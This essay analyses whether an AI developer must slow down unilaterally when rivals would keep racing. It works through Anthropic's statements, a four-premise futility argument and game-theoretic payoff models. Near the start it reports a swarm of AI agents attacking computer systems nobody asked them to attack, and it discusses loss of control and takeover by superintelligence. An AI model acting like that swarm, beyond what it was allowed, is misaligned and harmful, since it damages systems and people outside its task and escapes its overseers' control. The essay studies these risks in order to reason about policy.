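# Unilateral restraint when rivals would race anyway

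## Races, restraint and what "required" means

Unilateral restraint means slowing down or stopping in a race without an agreement that the other parties will do the same. The dispute concerns agents who admit that their race is dangerous but justify staying in it by arguing that their rivals would continue without them.

Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, is a current example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described an incident that summer in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic builds systems of this general kind. In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei had argued that stopping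 would not help, because if one company did not build powerful AI, others would do so nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. By the autumn he wanted the whole field to slow down, but *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, still called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable".

The argument about rivals is only part of Amodei's case, which also rests on the benefits of AI, the belief that companies can build it safely, and the hope that a careful company will lead others to raise their standards. People in other fields make the same argument about rivals. Governments say that if they cut emissions, other countries would still burn coal. Arms exporters say that a buyer they turn away will find another seller, and weapons scientists say that the enemy's laboratories will develop the same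 weapons anyway.

In all these cases, a race is a contest in which each party gains by moving faster than the others, while their combined speed raises the risk of harm to all of them or to third parties. Two firms hurrying to release a better umbrella are not in a race in this sense, because their speed doesn't raise that risk. AI developers are in one, if their own staff are right. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of the companies that build the most capable models, including Amodei, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They saw a real risk that AI would advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, and "intense competitive pressure" on each company and country not to slow down alone.

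### Kinds of restraint

Restraint is conditional when an agent promises it only if others restrain themselves too, or when the agent restrains itself first but stops if they do not follow. In the first case, the agent waits for the others. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic expected that it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Amodei took the same position for the United States as a whole on 6 December 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too* (2026), he thought the chances of China joining a global pause were "very low" but that it was worth trying for. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, added that the freeze would have to be verifiable.

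Under the second arrangement, the agent goes first. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving proposed that a leading company stop its training runs, move the staff to safety research and products, and resume training if the pause does not lead others to pause. Irving calls this a unilateral pause, and it does start as one. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, similarly proposed that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China, and start again only if the talks fail and China seems set on racing.

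Promising to pause after someone else does requires no sacrifice until they act, whereas pausing first requires one from the start. Both need some test of whether the condition holds. Anthropic notes that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides whether those conditions are met. Irving doubts that companies are good at this, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals are doing.

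How far the agent is willing to fall behind is a separate matter. In a March 2026 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, distinguished between burning a lead and dropping out. An agent that is burning a lead slows down only as far as it can without being overtaken, so if it is nine months ahead, it has at most nine months to spend on safety. An agent that is dropping out slows or stops even though it will fall behind. It can still do safety research and share it, perhaps more than before, but others will determine how fast development proceeds.

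Burning a lead requires having one, and the usual way to get one is to race. The blogger Scott Alexander has defended such a strategy, called "plan C". As Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes it in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), the more careful companies build dangerous AI as far ahead of everyone else as they can, then work on its safety and release it just before less careful companies catch up. Amodei's January essay has a version for countries, in which controls on chip exports hold back the autocracies and give the democracies a buffer to "spend" on building more carefully. The size of any such lead is uncertain. The pseudonymous critic CA23, who reads Anthropic's strategy as racing first and burning the lead later, estimated in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026) that the company's lead might be less than a month.

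### Required in what sense, and of whom

Someone who says that Anthropic is required to stop may mean that carrying on would be morally wrong, so that others could fairly blame the company for it even if stopping would be a great sacrifice. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, takes roughly this view in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026). Mowshowitz argues that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop, and that they need "a damn good reason" to do anything else. This duty is strong, but a good enough reason could apparently lift it.

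"Required" can also mean prudent, in the sense that a clear-headed agent would choose restraint to further its own aims. An agent that acts imprudently makes a mistake but doesn't necessarily wrong anyone. Finally, people sometimes say that decency requires an act that is admirable but optional, which philosophers call supererogatory. For example, a researcher who gives up a fortune in company shares to leave a dangerous project may deserve praise without her colleagues deserving blame for staying.

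A company might have a duty to drop out even if doing so would ruin it, or it might prudently slow down for fear of lawsuits when it had no duty to. Carlsmith's list of reasons for dropping out includes both kinds of reason. One is that destroying humanity oneself is unacceptable "even if someone else is going to do it anyways", which is a claim about duty. Another is that dropping out slightly reduces the pressure on others to race, which matters to anyone who wants a slower race, whether or not they have a duty to drop out. The reply that stopping would do no good is close to a complete answer to the claim that a costly sacrifice would be prudent, but it answers a charge of wrongdoing only if an act that changes nothing cannot be wrong.

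The question of restraint is different for an employee than for a company. An employee's rivals are the other people who could do the same job. The employee does not set the company's pace and so has no lead to give up, but can choose to stay or to leave, with or without a public explanation. Alexander uses the label SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness") for the view that one must stop regardless of what rivals do. In Buterin's account, it applies to individual staff, who should quit at once and then explain their concerns to the media and to governments.

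A company sets its own pace and, unlike any employee, can move hundreds of people to other work. Its rivals are other companies, and Anthropic judged in its June essay that a pause by a single lab would change which lab leads without creating the wider deliberation that Anthropic thinks the world lacks.

A country can stop its companies from taking one another's place by binding them all by law, but foreign rivals would remain. If Washington ordered a pause, the restraint would be collective among American companies but unilateral for the United States, so the word "unilateral" is unclear unless one says whose restraint is meant. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a fear among American labs and policymakers that slowing down alone would cede the frontier to China. Lifland, who wants the pause, accepts that the American lead is far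 shorter than the many years of slowdown he thinks safety requires.

### Two games

Game theorists describe situations like these with payoff tables. In the tables below, A and B each choose whether to restrain themselves or race. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to A, the second is its value to B, and higher is better. The first game is a prisoner's dilemma.

| | B restrains | B races |
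|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player's best reply is the move with the highest payoff, given the other player's move. If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by racing. Racing is therefore A's best reply either way, and B's too, since the table is symmetrical. An equilibrium is a pair of moves from which neither player can gain by switching alone. The only equilibrium here is for both to race, which gives each player 1, although each would get 3 if both restrained.

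The second game is a stag hunt, named after a story about hunters who can bring down a stag only together, while each is tempted to go after a hare. The only change in payoffs is that racing against a restrained rival is now worth 2 instead of 4.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now does best to match B, restraining if B restrains and racing if B races. That gives two equilibria, one where both restrain and one where both race, and which one the players reach depends on what each expects of the other. Neither wants to cheat a partner who restrains, but each has reason to worry that the partner will race.

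The headline on the Axios report puts AI companies in the first game. Carlsmith doubts that AI development has to be like that, and offers some figures for a race between two countries to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. A country thinks that the chance of human extinction is 50% if it gets there first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Imagine that both countries think this way, each believing itself the safer of the two. (They cannot both be right, but payoffs depend on what the players believe.)

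Carlsmith leaves open what the surviving worlds are worth, so the scores here are assumptions. Extinction counts as 0, survival under one's own leadership as 100, survival under the rival's leadership as 50, and survival after joint restraint as 75, halfway between the two leadership scores. Against a restrained rival, rushing is then worth 50 (half of 100) and holding back is worth 67.5 (90% of 75). Against a rushing rival, holding back is worth 20 (40% of 50), and rushing as well, with an even chance of winning, is worth 35. With these scores, each country does best by copying the other, which makes the game a stag hunt.

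Now suppose that each country thinks a world led by the other is worth 0, the same as extinction, so that the value of surviving after joint restraint drops to 50. Holding back against a restrained rival is then worth only 45, less than the 50 from rushing. Against a rushing rival, rushing is worth 25 and holding back is worth 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, though the extinction risks are the same as before and only each side's dread of the other's victory has changed. On these assumptions, the situation becomes a prisoner's dilemma when the value of a world led by the rival falls below about 11 points out of 100.

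In both games, each side prefers universal restraint to a universal race. A party that thinks the danger is imaginary may not have this preference, in which case neither table applies to that party.

### Making a difference

To tell whether an act makes a difference, we compare what happens if the agent does it with what would happen otherwise, counting everyone else's reactions in both cases. Philosophers call this a counterfactual comparison. Suppose a company that does 100 units of dangerous research a year stops. Its rivals hire its staff and buy the chips it no longer needs, and together they do 70 more units than they otherwise would have. The company's restraint reduces the total by 30 units. If the rivals added 100 units, the total would stay the same, and if they added 120, the restraint would make matters worse.

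The effect of a company's stopping should be measured against what would have happened if it had continued. Risk may well be higher a year after the company stops than it was before, but the rest of the field was advancing anyway, so the increase does not show that stopping was useless. A world in which nobody does the research is also the wrong comparison, since no single company can bring that world about. In his November essay, Amodei makes the right kind of comparison when he describes Anthropic's founding purpose as reducing the overall risk from AI relative to what it would be if the company did not exist. He also grants that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that effect should be counted in the same comparison.

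Restraint can make a difference without guaranteeing safety, for example by lowering the chance of a catastrophe from 50% to 49%. If the catastrophe is human extinction, that difference is considerable. An individual employee's share of it may be far too small to measure without being zero.

Payoff tables need careful reading here because a best reply holds the rival's move fixed, while a counterfactual comparison lets it change. Suppose B sees A's move before choosing, and both would otherwise race. In the stag hunt, B answers restraint with restraint, so A's restraint raises both players' payoffs from 1 to 3. In the prisoner's dilemma, B still races, so A's payoff falls from 1 to 0 and B's rises from 1 to 4. Anthropic expects a similar result if one lab pauses, with the race continuing and someone else in front.

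## The futility argument, premise by premise

Until February 2026, Anthropic had publicly committed to pausing development if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes how the company then revised that policy. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change to *Time* magazine. He said the company didn't feel that unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

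Kaplan's remark goes in one step from a fact about rivals to a conclusion about Anthropic. The full argument has four premises:

1. My rivals will race whatever I do.
2. If they race, the harm will come whether or not I restrain myself.
3. My restraint would bring no other good, such as useful delay.
4. No one is required to bear a real cost for restraint that prevents no harm and brings no other good.
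5. So I am not required to restrain myself.

Premise 2 has to mean that the harm would be just as large and just as likely whether or not the agent holds back. On that reading, the argument is valid, meaning that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. Premises 1 and 2 together imply that the agent's restraint would prevent no harm, and premise 3 rules out any other benefit. Under premise 4, nobody has to make a real sacrifice for restraint that has no benefit. The argument also depends on restraint requiring a real sacrifice, so it doesn't apply to an agent who could stop without one.

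The conclusion doesn't follow if any one premise is removed. Without premise 1, the rivals might respond to restraint with restraint, as B does in the stag hunt. Without premise 2, they might keep racing but be less dangerous than if the agent had raced too. Without premise 3, the catastrophe might come a year later, giving everyone another year of life. Without premise 4, it might still be wrong to help cause a catastrophe, even when the help makes no difference. Kaplan's remark contains only premise 1, so a critic can agree that competitors are blazing ahead and dispute the other premises.

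### Two arguments often confused with it

In *Leviathan*, Thomas Hobbes imagined people living without a government to enforce their agreements. Certain rules, which he called laws of nature, would bring them peace if everyone followed them. But a man who kept all his promises where no one else did would "make himself a prey to others" and bring about his own ruin. Because the rules exist to preserve life, Hobbes concluded that people are always obliged to want them in force, but not always to follow them.

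Hobbes excuses people from restraint that would ruin them, even if it would help others. The futility argument applies only when restraint would help no one. Hobbes would not require a country to disarm alone if it would then be conquered, even if disarming would spare its neighbours a war. A rich company that gave up one line of research might have no effect on a race but be in no danger of ruin, so it could use the futility argument but not Hobbes's. His argument suits countries better than companies in general. He compared kings to gladiators with their weapons pointed at each other, whereas an AI company that stops training new models can still sell the ones it has.

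The two arguments conflict when the harm is extinction. If rivals are certain to kill everyone, an agent that drops out of the race loses only what it would have gained before the end, and is no more a victim than those who kept racing. An agent therefore has less to lose by stopping as the catastrophe becomes more certain.

The perversity argument, that restraint would make things worse, is also easy to confuse with the futility argument. The economist Albert Hirschman separated the two in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), a book about the arguments used against social reform since the French Revolution. His lecture on the unfinished book, *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (1988), defined the perversity thesis as the claim that a reform will produce the opposite of its aim. The futility thesis is that the reform will leave everything important as it was. Hirschman observed that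 it is difficult to argue both at once and that they generally come from different critics.

*Thoughts on Albert O. Hirschman's The Rhetoric of Reaction (1991)* (2013), a blog essay, repeats the book's example from American debates about welfare. Some critics argued that the middle class would end up with the money meant for the poor, and others that the money tempted poor people to stay out of work. These arguments conflict, because the money cannot tempt poor people who never receive it.

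Similarly, a pause cannot both leave the risk from AI unchanged and raise it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes a perversity argument, although Kaplan's remark sounds like a futility argument. The policy warns that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe", because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and responsible ones could no longer do safety research. PC Gamer quoted this passage to explain why Anthropic thought it futile to be the only company with such a commitment. But the passage implies that a careful company's presence in the race makes a difference, which premise 2 denies.

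A company can consistently believe that a pause would be useless at best and harmful at worst, but it can't use evidence that pausing has bad effects to show that pausing has no effect. *Reactionary rhetoric reconsidered* (Shorten, 2015) describes Hirschman's account, in which opponents of a reform first argue futility, then turn to perversity or another objection once the reform seems to be having effects. Shorten thinks Hirschman was too quick to treat this shift as calculated, since people can sincerely hold conflicting views.

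The two arguments also support different conclusions. Dunn (1991), in *A New Book by Albert Hirschman*, pointed out that the prospect of no important consequences is a much weaker reason against an action than the prospect of bad ones. While collecting signatures for Amnesty International, the blog's author met people who refused to sign because it couldn't make a difference, and was tempted to ask why, if it made no difference, they chose not to sign. An AI company can answer that stopping is expensive. Still, futility at most removes a reason to stop, while perversity, if true, is a reason to keep racing even for a company that would like to quit. Whether the more careful companies have that reason is a separate question.

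The futility and perversity arguments aren't wrong just because people have often misused them. *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022), a journal article on objections to recent reforms and a sequel of sorts to *The Rhetoric of Reaction*, concludes that evidence sometimes supports such claims but that they are often speculation.

### Certain, probable and partial futility

Restraint is certainly futile if it has no chance of reducing the harm. It is probably futile if it will most likely change nothing but might prevent the harm, like a pause with a 1% chance of persuading rivals to pause too. It is partly futile if it removes some but not all of the harm, as when rivals replace only part of the dangerous research a company gives up.

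The first three premises describe certain futility, but people often use the argument when they have shown only one of the weaker kinds. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists objections to slowing AI down, including that the effort is futile because "you'll probably just die a few years later". Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, suspects that people who worry about AI tend to treat any force above zero as if it were unlimited, so they count a regulation as worthless unless it stops every dangerous project. She calls this a weak guess and possibly unfair. Such reasoning is mistaken, because a regulation that stops half of the dangerous projects may prevent a great deal of harm.

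If restraint is only probably or partly futile, premise 4 doesn't apply, and the agent has to weigh the benefit against the cost. The usual way to do this is to compare expected values. Restraint is worth its cost if

chance of preventing the harm × size of the harm > cost of restraint.

Suppose, for illustration, that an attack by a swarm of AI agents, like the one Amodei fears, would do $500 billion of damage, and a $2 billion pause would make it one percentage point less likely. The pause would prevent $5 billion of damage on average, so it would be worth the cost even though it would change nothing 99 times out of 100. If the attack were certain to happen, a measure that reduced the damage by 1% would be worth the same $5 billion.

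The chance in the formula has to be a net figure. If the pause had a 1% chance of preventing an attack and a 0.8% chance of causing one, the net reduction would be 0.2 percentage points. That is worth $1 billion, less than the pause costs. A perversity argument can therefore change the result even if restraint isn't certain to backfire.

It also matters whose losses the agent counts. If the company's owners would suffer 1% of the damage from an attack, the pause saves them $50 million on average and costs them $2 billion. Racing is therefore in their interest, although the world as a whole would gain from the pause. Whether they are morally required to pause depends on how much weight they must give to other people's losses. Most people think it is morally acceptable to put oneself first to some extent, but less so for someone who would be helping to cause the harm than for someone who would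 only be failing to prevent it.

About 8 billion people are alive, so a pause that lowered the chance of human extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average, which is more than enough to justify most commercial sacrifices. But an equal chance that the pause would cause extinction would cancel that benefit. When the harm is this large, the cost to the company hardly matters, and whether restraint is justified depends on whether it is more likely to help or to hurt.

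### Five developers

Even if the other developers are going to race anyway (premise 1), whether the catastrophe will come anyway (premise 2) depends on how the developers' risks are related.

Suppose that five developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With four developers, it is about 34%. One developer's exit therefore lowers the risk by almost 7 percentage points, even though the other four race on as before. The reduction is less than 10 points because in some of the cases where that developer would have caused a catastrophe, another would have caused one too.

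A catastrophe may still happen if one developer leaves, but it is less likely. Premise 2 is therefore false, because it requires the catastrophe to be *as likely* without that developer. The premise is closer to the truth when there are many developers. With twenty such developers, the risk is about 88%, and one exit lowers it by only 1.4 points.

Now suppose that all five developers use the same training method, and that there is a 10% chance the method has a hidden flaw that leads to catastrophe whoever uses it. The total risk stays at 10% if one developer quits, and even if four do, because the one that remains is enough to cause the catastrophe, so premise 2 is true in this case.

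Real AI companies probably fall somewhere in between. They train their models in broadly similar ways but differ in how they test them and whom they let use them. In the middle row of the table, each developer has the same 10% risk as before, which combines a 5% chance of a flaw they all share with about a 5.3% chance of failing independently if there is no such flaw.

| How the failures are related | Risk with five developers | Risk with four | Effect of one exit |
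|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41.0% | 34.4% | 6.6 points lower |
| Partly shared | 27.5% | 23.5% | 4.0 points lower |
| Entirely shared | 10.0% | 10.0% | None |

Carlsmith makes a related point about two countries racing to build superintelligence. If their failures are not fully correlated, a country that rushes may add to the risk its rival already poses. If the added risk is large enough and the benefit of winning is too small to justify it, each country does better to go slowly even when the other rushes. Mutual restraint is then the only equilibrium, so the race is neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a stag hunt.

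The five-developer calculation also assumes that every developer gets a chance to cause the catastrophe. That seems right for a swarm of AI agents, which could escape from any company. It may be wrong for superintelligence if the first developer to build it can stop the others from doing so. Only the winner's risk would then count. If each of the five developers carried a 10% risk, the total would also be 10%, and one developer's exit could change who wins without changing that total.

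Finally, the calculation assumes that the other four developers' risks stay the same. Those risks might rise if the four hired the departing company's staff and raced harder. If the risks are independent, an increase from 10% to about 12.3% each would cancel the benefit of the exit, and a larger increase would make the total risk higher than if the company had stayed.

### What the conclusion leaves standing

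An agent who accepts all four premises can conclude that it does not have to stop, but not that it may speed up. The premises concern the effects of doing less, and doing more might still make the catastrophe likelier or bring it forward. If one of the five developers with independent risks rushed and doubled its own risk to 20%, the total risk would rise from 41% to about 48%. Accepting the premises also does not excuse an agent from precautions that require almost no sacrifice.

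A promise can also require what would otherwise be optional. Anthropic acknowledges in its new policy that the previous one committed it to keep the risk from its own models acceptable "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". Commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, argued that the company had broken a meaningful promise. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected the policy to change fundamentally. If the commitment was a promise, the company needs more than the futility argument to justify dropping it. Karnofsky had earlier suggested an "escape clause" that would let a company abandon its commitments if a rival without such commitments came close to building more capable models. A company that includes this clause from the start promises only conditional restraint.

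Premise 1 is also compatible with a duty to seek an agreement. It is about what rivals will do if one agent acts alone, and they may still be willing to stop together, as both players in the prisoner's dilemma would prefer. Hobbes thought no one was bound to make himself a prey, but he also thought everyone must "endeavour peace, as far as he has hope of obtaining it". In Hobbes's view, this effort has to be "unfeigned and constant", and a person must be willing to give up his freedom to do as he likes when others will do the same. Once he has enough security that others will keep the rules, he has no excuse for breaking them.

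Anthropic's current policy is similar in form. The company won't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations on its own, but it promises to argue for them, and it has made commitments that apply when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them too. One commenter on Karnofsky's essay wanted far more, arguing that if competition was forcing Anthropic to give up measures that were good for human survival, it should be telling the public loudly that a pause is possible and desirable. Karnofsky thought that political support for slowing AI had fallen well short of what he had hoped for, and that asking for too much could do harm. The commenter replied that this support depends partly on what the leading developers tell people. This exchange took place before Amodei called in the autumn for the whole field to slow down.

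## Whether rivals would race regardless

The futility argument starts from the claim that my rivals will race whatever I do. Its defenders can point out that the rivals are already racing, or argue that racing is in each rival's interest whatever the others do, so we should expect them to race.

Rivals' current racing is weaker evidence than it seems that they would race regardless. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, imagines chess champions playing hard at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Their effort doesn't make chess a good way to win anything. Similarly, the speed of AI developers doesn't show that speed serves their interests. They are also moving fast while everyone else is, whereas premise 1 concerns what they would do if one of the others held back.

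The argument from interest comes from the study of weapons. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an August 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, gives a simple version. Building bombs costs a country 1, and a country with bombs can take 2 from a country without them. If only one country builds, it gains 1 and the other loses 2. If both build, neither can take anything and each loses 1. Each country is better off building, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither built, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

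But unlike a bomb, advanced AI could act against the country that built it. In a 2023 essay for *Time*, Grace argued that in an AI race "the winner may be advanced AI itself", so rushing can be the losing move. She compared the situation to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person is tempted to sprint because he thinks he would do it more carefully than Bob, who might sprint too.

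### The point where racing stops paying

The August essay turns this idea into a model. Two sides can each build superintelligence or hold back. Whoever builds it first either keeps control of it and takes an amount W from the loser, or loses control of it, in which case both sides suffer a catastrophe of size D. The chance of losing control is p. If both build, each has an even chance of being first, and if neither does, nothing changes. One side's average payoffs are then:

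| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **I restrain** | 0 | −(1 − p)W − pD |
| **I race** | (1 − p)W − pD | −pD |

Racing against a restrained rival is worthwhile only if (1 − p)W > pD, where p is the probability that racing causes a catastrophe, W is the value of winning, and D is the harm from the catastrophe. This means p must be below W/(W + D). Below that threshold the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and above it a stag hunt. The threshold is 50% if the catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

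Suppose W is 10, D is 90 and p is 20%. Racing against a restrained rival is worth −10, so a side that trusts its rival to hold back will hold back too. But if the rival races, racing is worth −18 and restraint −26. Racing is the best reply to a racer at every value of p below 1, because in this model the first system determines the outcome and a second racer adds no danger. The model therefore undermines the prediction that rivals must race regardless, but it doesn't show that anyone should stop while their rivals race.

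The result changes if a second racer adds to the danger. If each side's system had an independent 20% chance of causing the catastrophe, the chance with two racers would be 36%. Joining a rival's race would then be worth −32.4 and staying out −26, so restraint would be better even if the rival raced. In general, restraint is the better reply to a racer when p exceeds W/D, which is about 11% when D is nine times W. In a reply to a comment, the essay's author accepted that a mutual pause can become the only equilibrium if a loser's AI can also cause the catastrophe.

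Whether the people in charge think the danger is above the crossover depends on both their risk estimates and how much they value winning. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have declined to give figures but agree that it isn't zero. It treats nine to one as a conservative ratio, since the catastrophe means losing control of the future and probably extinction. That may be right for humanity, but less clearly so for the person deciding. One commenter noted that someone who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might see an early win as the difference between dying and living more or less forever. For an executive who values winning that highly, W could be close to D, and a 10% risk would be far below the crossover.

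### What happens after a pause

In Carlsmith's example of two countries, with the scores used earlier, enough dread of the rival's victory turned a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. In the August model, how bad it is to lose has no effect on the crossover. The results differ because nothing follows a joint pause in the August model, whereas in Carlsmith's example somebody eventually builds superintelligence, though more safely. A country that can't bear to lose therefore has reason to fear a pause too, because the rival may win after it ends. Carlsmith's assumption seems more realistic for a pause of a few years, so the fear of losing probably matters more than it does in the August model.

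Carlsmith also warns that some players may not believe in the danger. One such player is enough to make premise 1 true for everyone else. If, with the payoffs above, one side puts p at 20% and the other at 1%, the second side values racing alone at 9 and will race whatever the first side does. The first side's best reply is then to race too, even though it thinks the race is a disaster.

Such a rival might still accept a treaty that bound both sides, because it values a pause at 0 and a race at −0.9. A rival that saw no danger and expected to win would refuse even that treaty.

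### Front-runners and laggards

Most real rivals are not evenly matched. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states, one of which may be ahead. Each state either races, with a 15% chance of losing control if it wins, or pauses. A state that pauses still develops superintelligence, slowly and with no risk of losing control, so it can still get there first, but less often. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth less, and C is the harm to both states from an uncontrolled superintelligence.

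For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty, their formulas give two thresholds. Both states race if C is below about 1.6. Both pause if C is above about 8.9, even against a racer. In between, each does best to copy the other, as in a stag hunt. The thresholds fall if the technology is less certain or if winning matters less:

| Evenly matched states | Racing is best whatever the rival does | Copying the rival is best | Pausing is best whatever the rival does |
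|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little uncertainty | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty | C below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |
| Smaller winner's advantage, little uncertainty | C below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | above 5.9 |

The right-hand column describes states that would stop unprompted, which seems to count against premise 1, but this result depends on the model's unusual kind of pause. In the first row, a state that pauses against a racer still wins about 18% of the time, and because it wins safely, the overall risk of catastrophe falls from 15% to about 12%. If a paused state could never win, which is closer to what most people mean by a moratorium, its restraint would leave the risk at 15%, and racing would again be the best reply to a racer.

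Suppose instead that one state has a large lead and would win an equal race 95% of the time. It does best to pause however small C is, because it will probably win anyway. The laggard can raise its chance of winning from 5% to 19% by racing while the leader pauses, and it will do so unless C is above about 3.9. Premise 1 is then true of the laggard, but the leader has no reason to invoke the futility argument, because pausing is in its own interest.

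Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model simplifies by having states move only once, act as single decision-makers and agree on how bad a catastrophe would be. They expect that adding players would leave less room for a stable pause. The 15% figure draws on surveys of AI researchers, who don't decide what governments do. Two of the paper's seven authors also work at the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit superintelligence in October 2025.

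*The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language summary from KU Leuven's Chair Ethics and AI, concedes that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect to gain from racing. It argues that these perceptions are shifting, citing an open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, opinion polls and new government AI safety institutes. This is fair evidence of what researchers and voters think, but only indirect evidence of what the people who would order a pause think.

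Analysts at RAND, an American research organisation, have also differed. Abraham, Kavner and Moon expressed the pessimistic view in the title of their paper, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. But Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, found that adding shared existential risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

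### The case that racing is unavoidable

A defender of premise 1 can grant that the race is a stag hunt and still expect everyone to race. In a 2024 passage that *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, imagined Washington and Beijing both taking the danger seriously, but also realising that being a few months behind "could mean being permanently left behind". He thought any arms control arrangement would be extremely unstable, because in a close race either side could break out quickly and each would know that the other could.

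Hunter Ash, whom the essay also quotes, adds that AI has no equivalent of nuclear deterrence. A country can build nuclear weapons, leave them unused and still retaliate if attacked. If superintelligence is as powerful as people fear, building it and using it are the same act, and a country that kept its promise not to build it would have nothing to retaliate with. Ash also thinks a treaty would be nearly impossible to enforce, because software is harder to check than missile silos, which inspectors can count.

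How much trust would an agreement need? In the August model, restraint is the better bet only if the chance that the rival will restrain itself is greater than (1 − p)W/(pD). When the catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, this gives:

| Chance of catastrophe if anyone builds | Confidence needed that the rival will hold back |
|---|---|
| 11% | 90% |
| 15% | 63% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 11% |

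Ash claimed that deterrence fails unless the chance of catastrophe is "well north of 50%". This is too strong, since at 20% a side needs less than 50% confidence that its rival will also pause. But the pessimists have a good point when the chance of catastrophe is just above the crossover. At 11%, a joint pause is an equilibrium in theory, but a treaty that left a one-in-five chance of secret cheating would not sustain it.

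More rivals make the problem worse. If a company has four rivals and each is 90% likely to hold back, independently of the others, the chance that all four do is only 66%. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that matches people in all areas. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though they know that achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. This is probably the hardest result to reconcile with the hope that self-interest will stop the race, because the firms understand the danger.

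In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that the view that nations should race rests on four assumptions: that AGI is feasible soon, that controlling it first gives a "decisive strategic advantage" (enough power to dominate everyone else), that national security depends on who gets this advantage, and that others are racing or soon will be. They dispute the second and the fourth.

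A decisive advantage may require a big lead. If AI improves in small steps, a country at step 30 might dominate one at step 15 but not one at step 29. Big leads are also hard to keep. Companies cannot yet stop a capable state from stealing their models, and a government that saw its rival about to achieve dominance might sabotage or even bomb the rival's data centres. An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, could create a big lead, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of it. None of this is conclusive, but if it is right, losing by a few months or trusting a rival who cheats would be less terrible than Aschenbrenner supposed.

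Their payoff tables support the argument less than they appear to. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 3 for joint restraint, 4 for racing alone, 2 for a joint race and 0 for restraining alone. They then reduce the payoff for a joint race to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe, and for racing alone to 3 because a decisive advantage is doubtful, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with these payoffs, racing does as well as restraint if the rival holds back and better if the rival races, so a cautious player would still race. They ask readers not to rely on the exact numbers, and their own reasoning could justify a further reduction. A country that races alone also risks a catastrophe, and if that risk lowered its payoff below 3, the game would be a stag hunt.

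Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum saw no real race to AGI in 2025. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and many developers published their models openly. They also cited research that found no good evidence of a Chinese race to AGI in either public rhetoric or spending. Supporters of racing have pointed to Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, who announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Although this is a company's plan rather than a state's, a state would not need to race if its companies did so for it.

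Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think no rival is ever certain to race no matter what, which in effect rejects premise 1. They therefore decline to say whether a country should race against such a rival.

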